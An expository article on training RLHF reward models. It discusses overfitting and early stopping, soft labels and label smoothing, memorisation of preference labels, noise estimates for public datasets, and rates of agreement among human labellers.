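This problem should be smaller in a real reward model than in the example. The example gives each option its own independent score, whereas a network computes every score from the text with shared weights. Correct labels on many polite refusals therefore work against a wrong label on a similar one. Training also stops after a finite number of updates. Shared weights help least with outputs that resemble nothing else in the data, because a large network can adjust their scores almost independently.

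### Why the loss gets worse before the accuracy does

Unlike accuracy, the log loss registers growing overconfidence. Suppose a reward model orders all of its training pairs correctly but only 70 of 100 validation pairs, and that every margin has the same size. As the margins grow, the two losses go in opposite directions:

| Size of every margin | Training loss, all pairs right | Validation loss, 70 of 100 right | Validation accuracy |
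|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.51 | 70% |

The validation loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, where the model gives its choices a 70 percent probability and is right 70 percent of the time. Beyond a margin of about 1.8, the model still orders 70 percent of new pairs correctly, but its loss is above 0.693, the loss of a network that gives every output the same score.

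It is therefore important to check whether a report of overfitting refers to loss or accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues described a worsening of validation loss, and Zhu and colleagues' curves also show loss. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy worsened too, but only slightly.

A rise in validation loss is also easier to repair than a drop in accuracy. In the example, dividing every score by 6 shrinks margins of 5 to 0.83 and brings the loss back down from 1.51 to 0.61. *WildReward* uses the same kind of rescaling to fix calibration, but it can't recover lost accuracy.

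Because best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, it can tolerate a rising validation loss for longer than reinforcement learning can. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the scores, because it weighs them against a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If overfitting scaled all the scores by the same factor, the developer could compensate by adjusting the penalty. But overfitting inflates some scores much more than others, as the three-option example shows, and no single adjustment corrects that.

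### How many epochs are safe?

The common advice is to stop training after one epoch. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that their reward model was fairly insensitive to the learning rate but quite sensitive to the number of epochs, and they trained it for one. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) also trained for one epoch in *Llama 2*, Meta's report on its open language models, because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments.

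Other researchers have trained for longer without much harm. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets until validation accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. For a separate analysis they trained for five epochs, and they mention that accuracy still hadn't dropped significantly. This evidence against the rule is weaker than it looks, because only one of the three datasets has labels from people hired to compare outputs. The second uses votes on a question-and-answer website, and an automatic procedure generated the third. The remark also covers only accuracy, which can stay level while the loss rises.

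Their models also seem to have fitted the training labels much less closely. From the second to the fifth epoch, the margins on most training pairs averaged close to zero and changed little, whereas Wang and colleagues saw probabilities near 0 and 1 by the end of the second epoch. A reward model that hasn't yet fitted its training labels is unlikely to have overfitted them much, however many epochs it has trained for.

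Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on 30 different splits of MultiPref, a dataset in which four people label each comparison. Two epochs of training gave better results than three on held-out MultiPref pairs, but three gave better results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts and labels. The gains on RewardBench 2 were concentrated in the category that tests whether a model can detect off-topic answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the third epoch improved this one skill, which transfers to other data, while the model overfitted to other patterns in MultiPref.

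If that is right, even a single model trained on a single dataset has no one best stopping point. A developer who relied on validation pairs from the same source as the training data would have stopped at two epochs and missed the improvement on the benchmark.

Epochs are also a poor unit for comparing experiments, because how closely a network fits its data in one pass depends on the learning rate, the batch size and how often the same text recurs. Wang and colleagues used batches of 32 pairs, while Singhal and colleagues updated after every 4 pairs at twice the learning rate. One epoch seems a sensible default for a large pretrained network with one label per pair, but the validation curve is better evidence of when to stop, and it is easy to plot.

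*FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka et al., 2026) trained reward models to predict which computer-generated floor plans architects prefer. Ten practising architects each ranked sets of four plans, and after filtering, the rankings gave 90,600 preference pairs. Rotating a floor plan doesn't usually make it better or worse, so the researchers added up to twelve rotated copies of each pair, for a total of about 1.2 million pairs.

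Training ran for 5,000 updates on 256 pairs each, or 1.28 million pairs in total. This was slightly more than one pass through the enlarged dataset, but it exposed the network to each architect's judgement about 15 times. Validation accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off within the first few thousand updates. The larger models levelled off at a higher accuracy.

Under a strict reading of the one-epoch rule, 15 exposures to each judgement should have caused serious overfitting. If the plateau began at update 2,000, for instance, the network had by then seen each judgement about six times, and validation accuracy had been rising for much of that time. The rotations probably helped prevent serious overfitting, because a rotated plan has different coordinates, so a network can't recognise it from the exact numbers and has to learn something about the layout. The researchers had also removed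 pairs in which an architect's ranking contradicted the same architect's ratings, and they lowered the learning rate as training went on, so the last updates changed the network very little.

The flat validation curve is unlikely to come from leakage between the training and validation sets. The researchers put all the pairs from each labelling session in the same set, and they added the rotated copies only after the split. The reward model could still be growing more overconfident while the curve stays flat, because accuracy doesn't measure confidence.

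### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the version of the model that does best on the validation set. For Wang and colleagues' standard model, that means stopping at around 4,500 updates, before the decline.

Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early protects against rare wrong labels. If all options start with equal scores, then after a single update on the whole dataset, each option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose that in their example the only comparison involving option 3 is labelled wrongly. Option 1 then has 731 wins and 270 losses, a difference of +461, while option 2 has −462 and option 3 has +1. Option 1 is still far ahead because one wrong label can shift a score by only one unit after a single update, whereas training to completion lets the same label shift the score without limit.

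Stopping early helps protect against mistaken labels but can misrank options, because wins minus losses depends on how often labellers compared an option as well as on how good it is. An option that won 60 of 100 comparisons scores +20, while one that won 9 of 10 against the same opponents scores only +8. A model stopped this early would rank them in the wrong order. More training would correct the order, but the model would also fit more of the mistaken labels.

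### Soft labels

Soft labels change the target so that the loss has a minimum at a finite margin. Instead of treating the recorded choice as certain, the developer gives it a probability of 1 − α and the opposite choice a probability of α:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m)

This loss is smallest when σ(m) = 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2. A margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.51, compared with 0.33 at the minimum, so the optimiser now reduces margins above 2.2.

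Wang and colleagues tested this on the tenth of their training pairs with the strongest preferences. With ordinary labels, the training loss quickly fell almost to zero while the validation loss rose, which they took as a sign that the network was learning superficial patterns. Soft labels kept the training loss away from zero and improved validation performance significantly. On pairs that were nearly tied, soft labels had almost no effect, presumably because a network that can't tell two outputs apart is unlikely to be overconfident about them.

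They also tried soft labels on the full dataset, but only for pairs where the vote contradicted the recorded label, and added a term meant to widen the score gap on clear-cut pairs. They evaluated the results on three sets of validation labels: the original human ones, a set produced by GPT-4, and the subset on which the two agreed. The model with soft labels was stable on all three. The standard model fluctuated considerably on the two sets that involved GPT-4, but did better than the soft-label model on the original human labels.

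Wang and colleagues interpret that advantage as overfitting to noise. Random mistakes can't fully explain it, because nobody can predict them on new pairs. The standard model must have learned a pattern in the crowdworkers' choices that GPT-4's labels didn't share. That pattern could be a bad habit, such as favouring answers that merely sound confident, or a real preference. The experiment can't distinguish these, so it doesn't show that the softened model was better at predicting what people want.

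### Iterative data smoothing

A fixed α softens every label it applies to by the same amount. The method that Zhu and colleagues propose, iterative data smoothing, adjusts each label separately, using the model's own predictions. After each epoch, the new label is a weighted average of the old label and the probability that the model now gives to the recorded choice:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(m)

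Every label starts at 1. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7 in their experiments with neural networks. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the label becomes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the model gives it only 0.2, the label drops to 0.44, which slightly favours the other output.

The method relies on the model learning some choices faster than others. When many comparisons support a choice, the model becomes confident in it early, before its label has softened much. When only one isolated comparison supports a choice, the scores have hardly moved by the time the label starts to soften. The label then moves towards one half, so training does little to push the scores apart.

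The speeds have to be chosen carefully. Zhu and colleagues show that, for a pair with mixed labels, the process settles only when the two scores are equal and the label is one half. Running it long enough would erase what the model had learned about that pair. Iterative data smoothing therefore still depends on when training stops, although the timing should matter less.

In their main test, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. They replaced the human labels with choices drawn from the predicted probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one to two epochs. With iterative data smoothing, it fell and then levelled off, and the larger models improved more after the first epoch.

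The test favoured the method in some ways. The labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so they contained random variation but none of the biases or differences between people found in human labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overfitting. After each epoch, they restored the version of the model with the lowest validation loss, so early stopping may account for some of the smooth decline. Softer labels also directly limit the margins, so they should lower the loss even if the model orders no more pairs correctly.

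### Ranking the comparisons themselves

Kaufmann and colleagues came across another restraint on overconfidence while working on a different problem. Their method ranks whole comparisons by how strong the preference seems to be, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences wider margins. For two comparisons with margins s₁ and s₂, where the first preference is the stronger, the loss is

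loss = −log[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] − log[e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)]

If both margins widen together, this loss levels off at 0.693 instead of approaching zero, so making the model more confident about everything soon stops reducing the loss. The loss can still fall if the first margin grows faster than the second, but then the model has to learn which preference is stronger.

Even when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked the comparisons at random, their models beat the three-epoch Bradley-Terry model on held-out MultiPref pairs. The random rankings contained no information about people's preferences, so the improvement probably came from the restraint on the margins. On RewardBench 2, however, the models clearly improved only when the rankings reflected how much the four labellers had agreed. Those rankings raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over the three-epoch model.

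## What does near-perfect training accuracy show?

A reward model with training accuracy near 100 percent has learned to reproduce almost all of its training labels. This shows that the optimiser worked, the network is large enough for the dataset, and a single score per output can account for almost every label. It is very little evidence that the labels are right. If a bug swapped the preferred and rejected outputs in every pair, training accuracy could still reach 100 percent, and the model would give its highest scores to the worst outputs.

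A low training accuracy is more informative than a near-perfect one. If accuracy stalls at 80 percent after many epochs, either something is wrong with the training (the network may be too small, or the learning rate too low) or the labels contradict one another, so that no set of scores can fit them all.

### When a perfect fit is impossible

Labels can contradict one another when several people label the same pair. If seven labellers prefer A to B and three prefer B to A, the model has to score one of the two higher, so it can match at most seven of the ten labels.

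Labels on different pairs can also form a cycle. Suppose the labels say that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The three margins always add up to zero:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

If labellers prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward model can match at most two of the three labels, because the three score differences sum to zero and can't all be positive. The log loss for this cycle is smallest when all three scores are equal, so small accidental differences between the scores decide which labels the model matches.

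If the labels contain no contradictions of either kind, the outputs can be ranked consistently with every label. Giving higher-ranked outputs higher scores then matches all the labels, and a large enough network can usually learn such scores.

In most preference datasets, labels have little chance to contradict each other. Each output usually belongs to only one pair, so no other label can conflict with that pair's label. Labels chosen by coin flips would be just as consistent. Pairs taken from a ranking do share outputs, but their labels all follow the same order, so they can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

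Suppose that for every pair, 75 percent of people prefer the same output. The highest possible training accuracy then depends on how many people label each pair:

| Labels per pair | Highest possible training accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 78% |
| Very many | 75% |

With three labels for each pair, all three agree 44 percent of the time, and the rest of the time the model can match only two of them. People disagree equally often in every row of the table. With one label per pair, about a quarter of the labels still come from people in the minority, but nothing in the dataset shows which ones, so training accuracy can reach 100 percent however noisy the labels are.

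### Fitting random labels

The classic demonstration comes from image recognition. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. These are some of their results without regularisation:

| Network and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
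|---|---|---|
| Inception, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| Fully connected network, true labels | 100% | 52.39% |
| Inception, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would get 10 percent of the test images right, so the network in the last row had learned nothing useful. Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for the random labels, which took only modestly longer to fit. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95.2 percent of about a million random labels. When they randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

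*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the classical expectation that a network able to learn only simple patterns would fail to fit random labels, and that its high training error would reveal the problem. The table shows that these networks can fit random labels. It also shows that a perfect fit isn't a bad sign in itself, since the network in the first row fitted its training set perfectly and still did well on new images.

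Reward models have far more capacity to memorise than the Inception network. The 7-billion-parameter reward model in the previous section had about 46,000 weights per label, while Inception had about 33 per training image. But memorisation also depends on how a network is trained. AlexNet, another network Zhang and colleagues trained, failed to fit random labels when they penalised large weights, so whether a given training setup can memorise its labels has to be tested.

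Afsharrad and colleagues ran a similar experiment on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They replaced some of the graded preferences in the HelpSteer2 dataset with random grades, trained for five epochs, and tested the model on benchmarks with clean labels. Its RewardBench score was 84.3 percent with the original labels, 75.7 with half replaced, 72.2 with three quarters replaced, and 53.2, close to chance, with all replaced. The score falls slowly at first partly because a random grade often favours the right output by luck, so replacing three quarters of the grades reverses only about a third of the preferences.

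*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data with some of the labels swapped. A model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, stayed above 61 percent accuracy with up to 30 percent of labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50 percent. The average margin was much more sensitive, halving when about 16 percent of the labels were swapped. For a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the margin halved at about 33 percent. Accuracy on clean labels therefore falls fairly slowly as label noise increases, while training accuracy may not fall at all.

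### Which pairs does a reward model memorise?

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation pair by pair. They trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of the same dataset, so that each pair was in the training set for 20 models and held out for the other five. A pair's memorisation score is

average probability given to the label when the pair was in training − average probability when it was held out

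If the models gave a label a probability of 0.95 after training on it and 0.40 otherwise, the score would be the difference, 0.55. A pair that the models order confidently whether or not they trained on it scores close to zero, because training on it changes the probability very little.

The experiment used two datasets of human choices, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000 pairs). After three epochs, the models gave most training labels a high probability, even though training had adjusted only about 2 percent as many weights as the network contains. Five runs on PRISM continued to ten epochs, and Verhoeven and colleagues concluded from the loss curves that these models had memorised every pair. Held-out accuracy peaked after one epoch, then fell by the third from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community.

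Few pairs had a high memorisation score. In the PRISM pairs that did, the person had typically preferred a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. On new pairs the models tended to favour longer answers, so they could match these labels only by learning them individually. The same was true of many pairs in which the person had preferred a refusal. Much of the rise in training accuracy after the first epoch probably comes from learning exceptions like these.

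More surprisingly, Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models became especially confident on training pairs where people had a strong preference, but were hardly more confident on new pairs of this kind than on other new pairs. For PRISM, this may be partly an artefact of the training loss, which used people's ratings of how much better one answer was. The result on Community is better evidence, because that dataset has no such ratings and Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the strength of preference separately.

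The damage from memorisation can be much worse than two or three points. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models trained on the same data for a second epoch. Cohere therefore trained on each of its two datasets for only one epoch.

### A vote of ten reward models

A reward model that has fully fitted its training set agrees with every label, so it can't help identify doubtful ones. Wang and colleagues used ten reward models that still disagreed with some of their labels. They trained each model on the same pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, in a different random order, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, which means that the models, on average, gave a higher score to the output the labeller had rejected.

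The ten-model vote had a training accuracy of about 75 percent. Wang and colleagues list one epoch as their setting for reward models, which probably explains why the accuracy was so low. With many more epochs, the average margin would have become positive on nearly every pair, and the vote would have stopped being useful.

Some of the examples are easy to interpret. A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored an average of 9.16 higher than a reply that supplied one. The scores of two similar clarifying questions about a running routine differed by an average of only 0.0027.

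To check the vote, Wang and colleagues sorted the validation pairs by average margin and had GPT-4 label them again. They then compared GPT-4's choices with the original labels in groups of 500 pairs:

| Average margin of the group | GPT-4's agreement with the original labels |
|---|---|
| Highest | 95.6% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest | 16.4% |

Wang and colleagues also divided the training pairs into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set. Models trained on the next two tenths were about 50 percent accurate, so they had learned almost nothing that applied to new pairs. The remaining tenths all produced useful models. When the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest fifth and trained on those pairs again, validation accuracy improved.

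I don't think the training experiments establish Wang and colleagues' claim that the labels in the lowest fifth are incorrect. Random labels would give a validation accuracy of about 50 percent, so a result below that means the labels follow a pattern opposite to the main one in the dataset. But Wang and colleagues selected these pairs because their labels went against what the models had learned from the whole dataset, so I'm not surprised that training on them teaches the opposite pattern or that flipping them helps.

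For example, suppose most labellers prefer longer answers and a minority prefers shorter ones. The minority's labels would tend to end up in the lowest fifth. A model trained on them would learn to favour short answers and do badly on validation pairs. Flipping the labels would fix that, even though no labeller made a mistake. The brief answers that Verhoeven and colleagues' models had to memorise suggest something like this happens in real data.

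GPT-4's labels are more independent evidence, because GPT-4 took no part in the vote. It agreed with only 16.4 percent of these human labels, so many of them are probably mistakes. Still, GPT-4 may share the majority's tastes, and even a perfect model of the majority would contradict many honest labels. If 75 percent of people prefer the same output in each pair, a quarter of individual labels will go against the majority even when every labeller is careful.

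The vote can also miss mistakes. All ten models learned from the same labels, so if labellers often make the same error, the models will tend to learn it too. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) note in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that models in such a group may agree on the wrong preference.

Even when the labels are reliable, a near-perfect fit to the training data doesn't show that a reward model will do well on new pairs. The tenth of the dataset with the highest average margins should have the most reliable labels, judging by GPT-4's agreement with the labels on similar validation pairs. Yet training loss on this tenth fell almost to zero while validation loss rose, as the previous section described, and a model trained on it alone did worse on the validation set than models trained on some of the other tenths.

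### How noisy are public preference datasets?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of noisy labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
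| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab, a software library, flags a label when a classifier confidently predicts a different one. The estimate is the share of samples it flagged, and some of those flags will come from the classifier's own errors.

The large gap between the first three datasets and the last two is also open to doubt, because the samples are single outputs rather than preference pairs. This suits HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, where Pan and colleagues used ratings of individual outputs, but it suits HH-RLHF much less, because its labels only record which of two outputs was better. HH-RLHF has 321,600 samples, about two per comparison, so each output presumably counts separately, as preferred or rejected. A good answer that lost to an excellent one would then look like a labelling error.

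I would therefore not read the table's 39 percent as the rate at which Anthropic's labellers were wrong. Wang and colleagues' vote disagreed with about 25 percent of the labels in the same dataset, including some where the labeller honestly held a minority preference. The two methods measure different things, and neither gives an error rate.

A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that noise rates generally can't be worked out from noisy labels alone, and its method relies on a small set of clean ones. When each pair has only one label, a dataset where a quarter of people honestly disagree with the majority can look identical to one where everyone agrees but a quarter of the labels are mistakes.

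### Checks to ask for

Anyone who reports a high training accuracy can run a **shuffled-label control**, which means training a fresh model with the same settings and number of epochs on pairs whose preferred output is chosen at random. If the control also reaches 99 percent, then 99 percent on the real labels is no evidence that the model learned anything about people's preferences. If the control reaches only 60 percent, the real labels must contain patterns that made them easier to fit, though those patterns could be superficial.

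The random labels have to stay fixed throughout training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which covers image networks, found that accuracy on random labels stayed at chance when the labels were reshuffled every epoch, because the networks had nothing stable to memorise. For a ranking of four outputs, flipping a separate coin for each of the six pairs produces a cycle 62.5 percent of the time, which makes the control unfairly hard to fit. Shuffling the whole ranking avoids this.

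**Accuracy on first sight** of each batch is usually already in the training log. The figure from late in the first epoch is the most useful, because the model has learned most of the general patterns by then. If it is 70 percent and the finished model gets 99 percent on the same pairs, most of the 29-point difference probably comes from memorisation. The comparison is only fair if none of the outputs in those pairs appeared in an earlier batch.

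The most informative check is to collect new labels for some of the training pairs from people who haven't seen the original labels. Suppose again that in every pair, 75 percent of people prefer the same output. A model that has memorised the original labels will match only 62.5 percent of the new ones (0.75² + 0.25²), because it has also memorised the minority's choices. A model that always picks the majority's choice has a training accuracy of only about 75 percent, but it will match 75 percent of the new labels. Relabelling 500 independent pairs gives a margin of error of about 4 points, which is small enough to tell these two models apart.

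## How often do human labellers agree with one another?

When two people choose the better of two outputs, they usually agree 63 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The range comes from differences between groups of labellers, how similar the outputs were, and how the researchers handled ties.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25 percent. Tasks included choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story and the best summary of a Reddit post. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare Reddit summaries two at a time. The table also includes OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers, Anthropic's crowdworkers, the people who relabelled some of Anthropic's pairs for *Aligning to Illusions*, and the experts who compared long research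 reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026).

| Year and task | Who was compared | Options | Ties | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, story continuations | Two labellers | 4 | No tie option | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Author and labeller | 4 | No tie option | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two authors | 4 | No tie option | 62% | 0.49 |
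| 2019, Reddit summaries | Two labellers | 4 | No tie option | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Author and labeller | 4 | No tie option | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two authors | 4 | No tie option | 61% | 0.48 |
| 2020, Reddit summaries | Labeller and researcher | 2 | Excluded | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 2 | Excluded | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Two labellers | 2 | Excluded | 72% | 0.44 |
| 2022, InstructGPT | Two training labellers | 4 to 9, ranked | Not stated | 72.6% | 0.45 |
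| | Two held-out labellers | 4 to 9, ranked | Not stated | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| 2022, Anthropic dialogue | Researcher and crowdworker | 2 | Weakest preferences excluded | About 63% | 0.26 |
| 2026, Anthropic dialogue | New participant and original label | 2 | No tie option | 56.1% | 0.12 |
| 2026, research reports | Two experts | 2 | Not stated | 71.4% | 0.43 |

The kappa values are based on the assumptions that every option is equally popular and that the InstructGPT rates count pairs within each ranking. The main text of the 2019 paper gives 38 and 46 percent as the rates of agreement between authors and labellers, but the appendix gives them as the rates between pairs of labellers. The table follows the appendix, which has the full breakdown and error margins.

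### Why the rates are hard to compare

The number of options to choose from affects the raw percentages most. After correcting for chance, agreement among OpenAI's researchers about Reddit summaries was almost the same in 2019 and 2020, although the raw figures were 61 and 73 percent. The labellers' agreement with the researchers did improve, from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.54.

The similarity of the outputs affects agreement nearly as much. In a 2020 study of summaries, agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy, and the easiest compared a model's summary with one written by a person. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65 percent of the time on the hardest pairs, and about 80 percent on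 the easiest.

Agreement also varies by subject. The experts comparing research reports had a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. If the two options were equally popular, those kappas would mean agreeing on 75 percent and 67 percent of pairs.

Excluding ties also raises agreement, and it can remove a lot of data. About 26 percent of the labels are ties in MultiPref, the dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used. Each pair in it has labels from two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers.

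The InstructGPT figures give reason to doubt that training and screening explain high agreement between labellers. OpenAI screened its training labellers partly on how well they agreed with researchers, but the held-out labellers, who came from the same vendors and did not take the screening test, agreed with each other more often.

High agreement can also come from a shared bad habit. In 2019, labellers agreed with each other about Reddit summaries more than they agreed with the researchers (46 against 38 percent, with wide margins of error). Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking whether summaries copied sentences from the post, a quick and fairly safe way to avoid inaccurate ones. The policy trained on their labels mostly copied whole sentences, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time.

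### Why some datasets report a kappa near 0.9

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons, far above anything in the table. Labellers chose one of six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The kappa is weighted, so it penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

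Most of the difference comes from filtering. Three to five people labelled each pair. Before measuring agreement, the researchers kept only the three labels closest to one another, then discarded the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had used the same procedure on an earlier dataset and reported the kappa at each stage:

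| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| Closest three per pair, wide spreads discarded | 0.843 |
| Pairs averaging close to zero also discarded | 0.878 |

This kind of filter produces a high kappa almost regardless of the labels. Suppose three labellers each pick one of the six grades at random. Of the 216 possible sets of answers, 60 span two points or less. Discarding the other 156 leaves labels with a weighted kappa of 0.83.

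The filter removed only 10 percent of pairs in the earlier dataset, so the actual labellers were far from random. But the unfiltered 0.489 is a much better guide to how often two people agree. Removing contested pairs may well be sensible when preparing training data, but the resulting kappa describes only the pairs that remain.

### What labellers disagree about

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish noise from signal in labellers' disagreement. Noise comes from lapses of attention, fatigue and unclear guidelines, and better procedure can reduce it. Kraus and Kroll argue that researchers should keep the signal, which comes from people's different beliefs and experiences.

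Even careful people are likely to disagree on some tasks. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers often had to choose among four summaries that each had a different fault, such as an inaccuracy or a missing topic. Two people could see the same faults and still disagree about which was worst.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to find out which causes are most common. They took pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which labellers preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. This left 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They developed a list of causes from 100 of these pairs per dataset, and three of them then checked it on 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent:

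| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
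| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response described the server's virtues in the first person and the other printed a command prompt for the user's input, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

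Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than labellers' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The "errors" row covers mistakes in the responses, which some labellers may have missed or forgiven, and no row covers a labeller who misread or clicked the wrong button. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text of the responses. Many pairs on which everyone agrees must differ in length too, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. (The three researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.)

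Better evidence for real differences in taste is that labellers had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Near-ties can't explain these disagreements, though misreadings could explain some.

People may also disagree because both responses are fine. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging the three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79 percent of prompts, at least two of the responses were each acceptable to a majority. Chua and colleagues attribute this to Malaysia's coexisting cultural and historical perspectives. For instance, the country's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

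Random acceptance is a simpler explanation that fits the 79 percent equally well. Participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study does show that people often find several responses acceptable, and a labeller forced to choose between two acceptable responses may have little reason to prefer one over the other.

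### How often does one person repeat a choice?

Disagreement between people is easier to interpret if we know how often one person disagrees with themselves. Few preference datasets include repeated comparisons, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored details about their lives. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

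| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what another user wanted. They still changed their minds, or stopped caring about the difference, on about a third of the pairs.

The 68 percent figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the margin is wider after accounting for there being only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, which makes the 68 percent look worse than rates that exclude ties.

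Even so, it suggests how much labellers could disagree without differing in taste. A person who picks their usual favourite 80 percent of the time will make the same choice twice 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical tastes and the same inconsistency would also agree on only 68 percent of pairs, which is close to many of the rates in the first table.

### Do some labels record no preference at all?

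Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels don't reflect any stable preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Other people form an opinion on the spot that depends on what they happen to notice.

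In PRISM, people rated responses out of 100, and in 683 cases the same person rated nearly identical exchanges twice. The two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 136 of those cases (20 percent). One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these inconsistent cases, in which the text was exactly the same. They classified 57 percent of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report. This percentage doesn't apply to labels in general, because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. In the other 80 percent of the 683 cases, the two ratings were less than 15 points apart.

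The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

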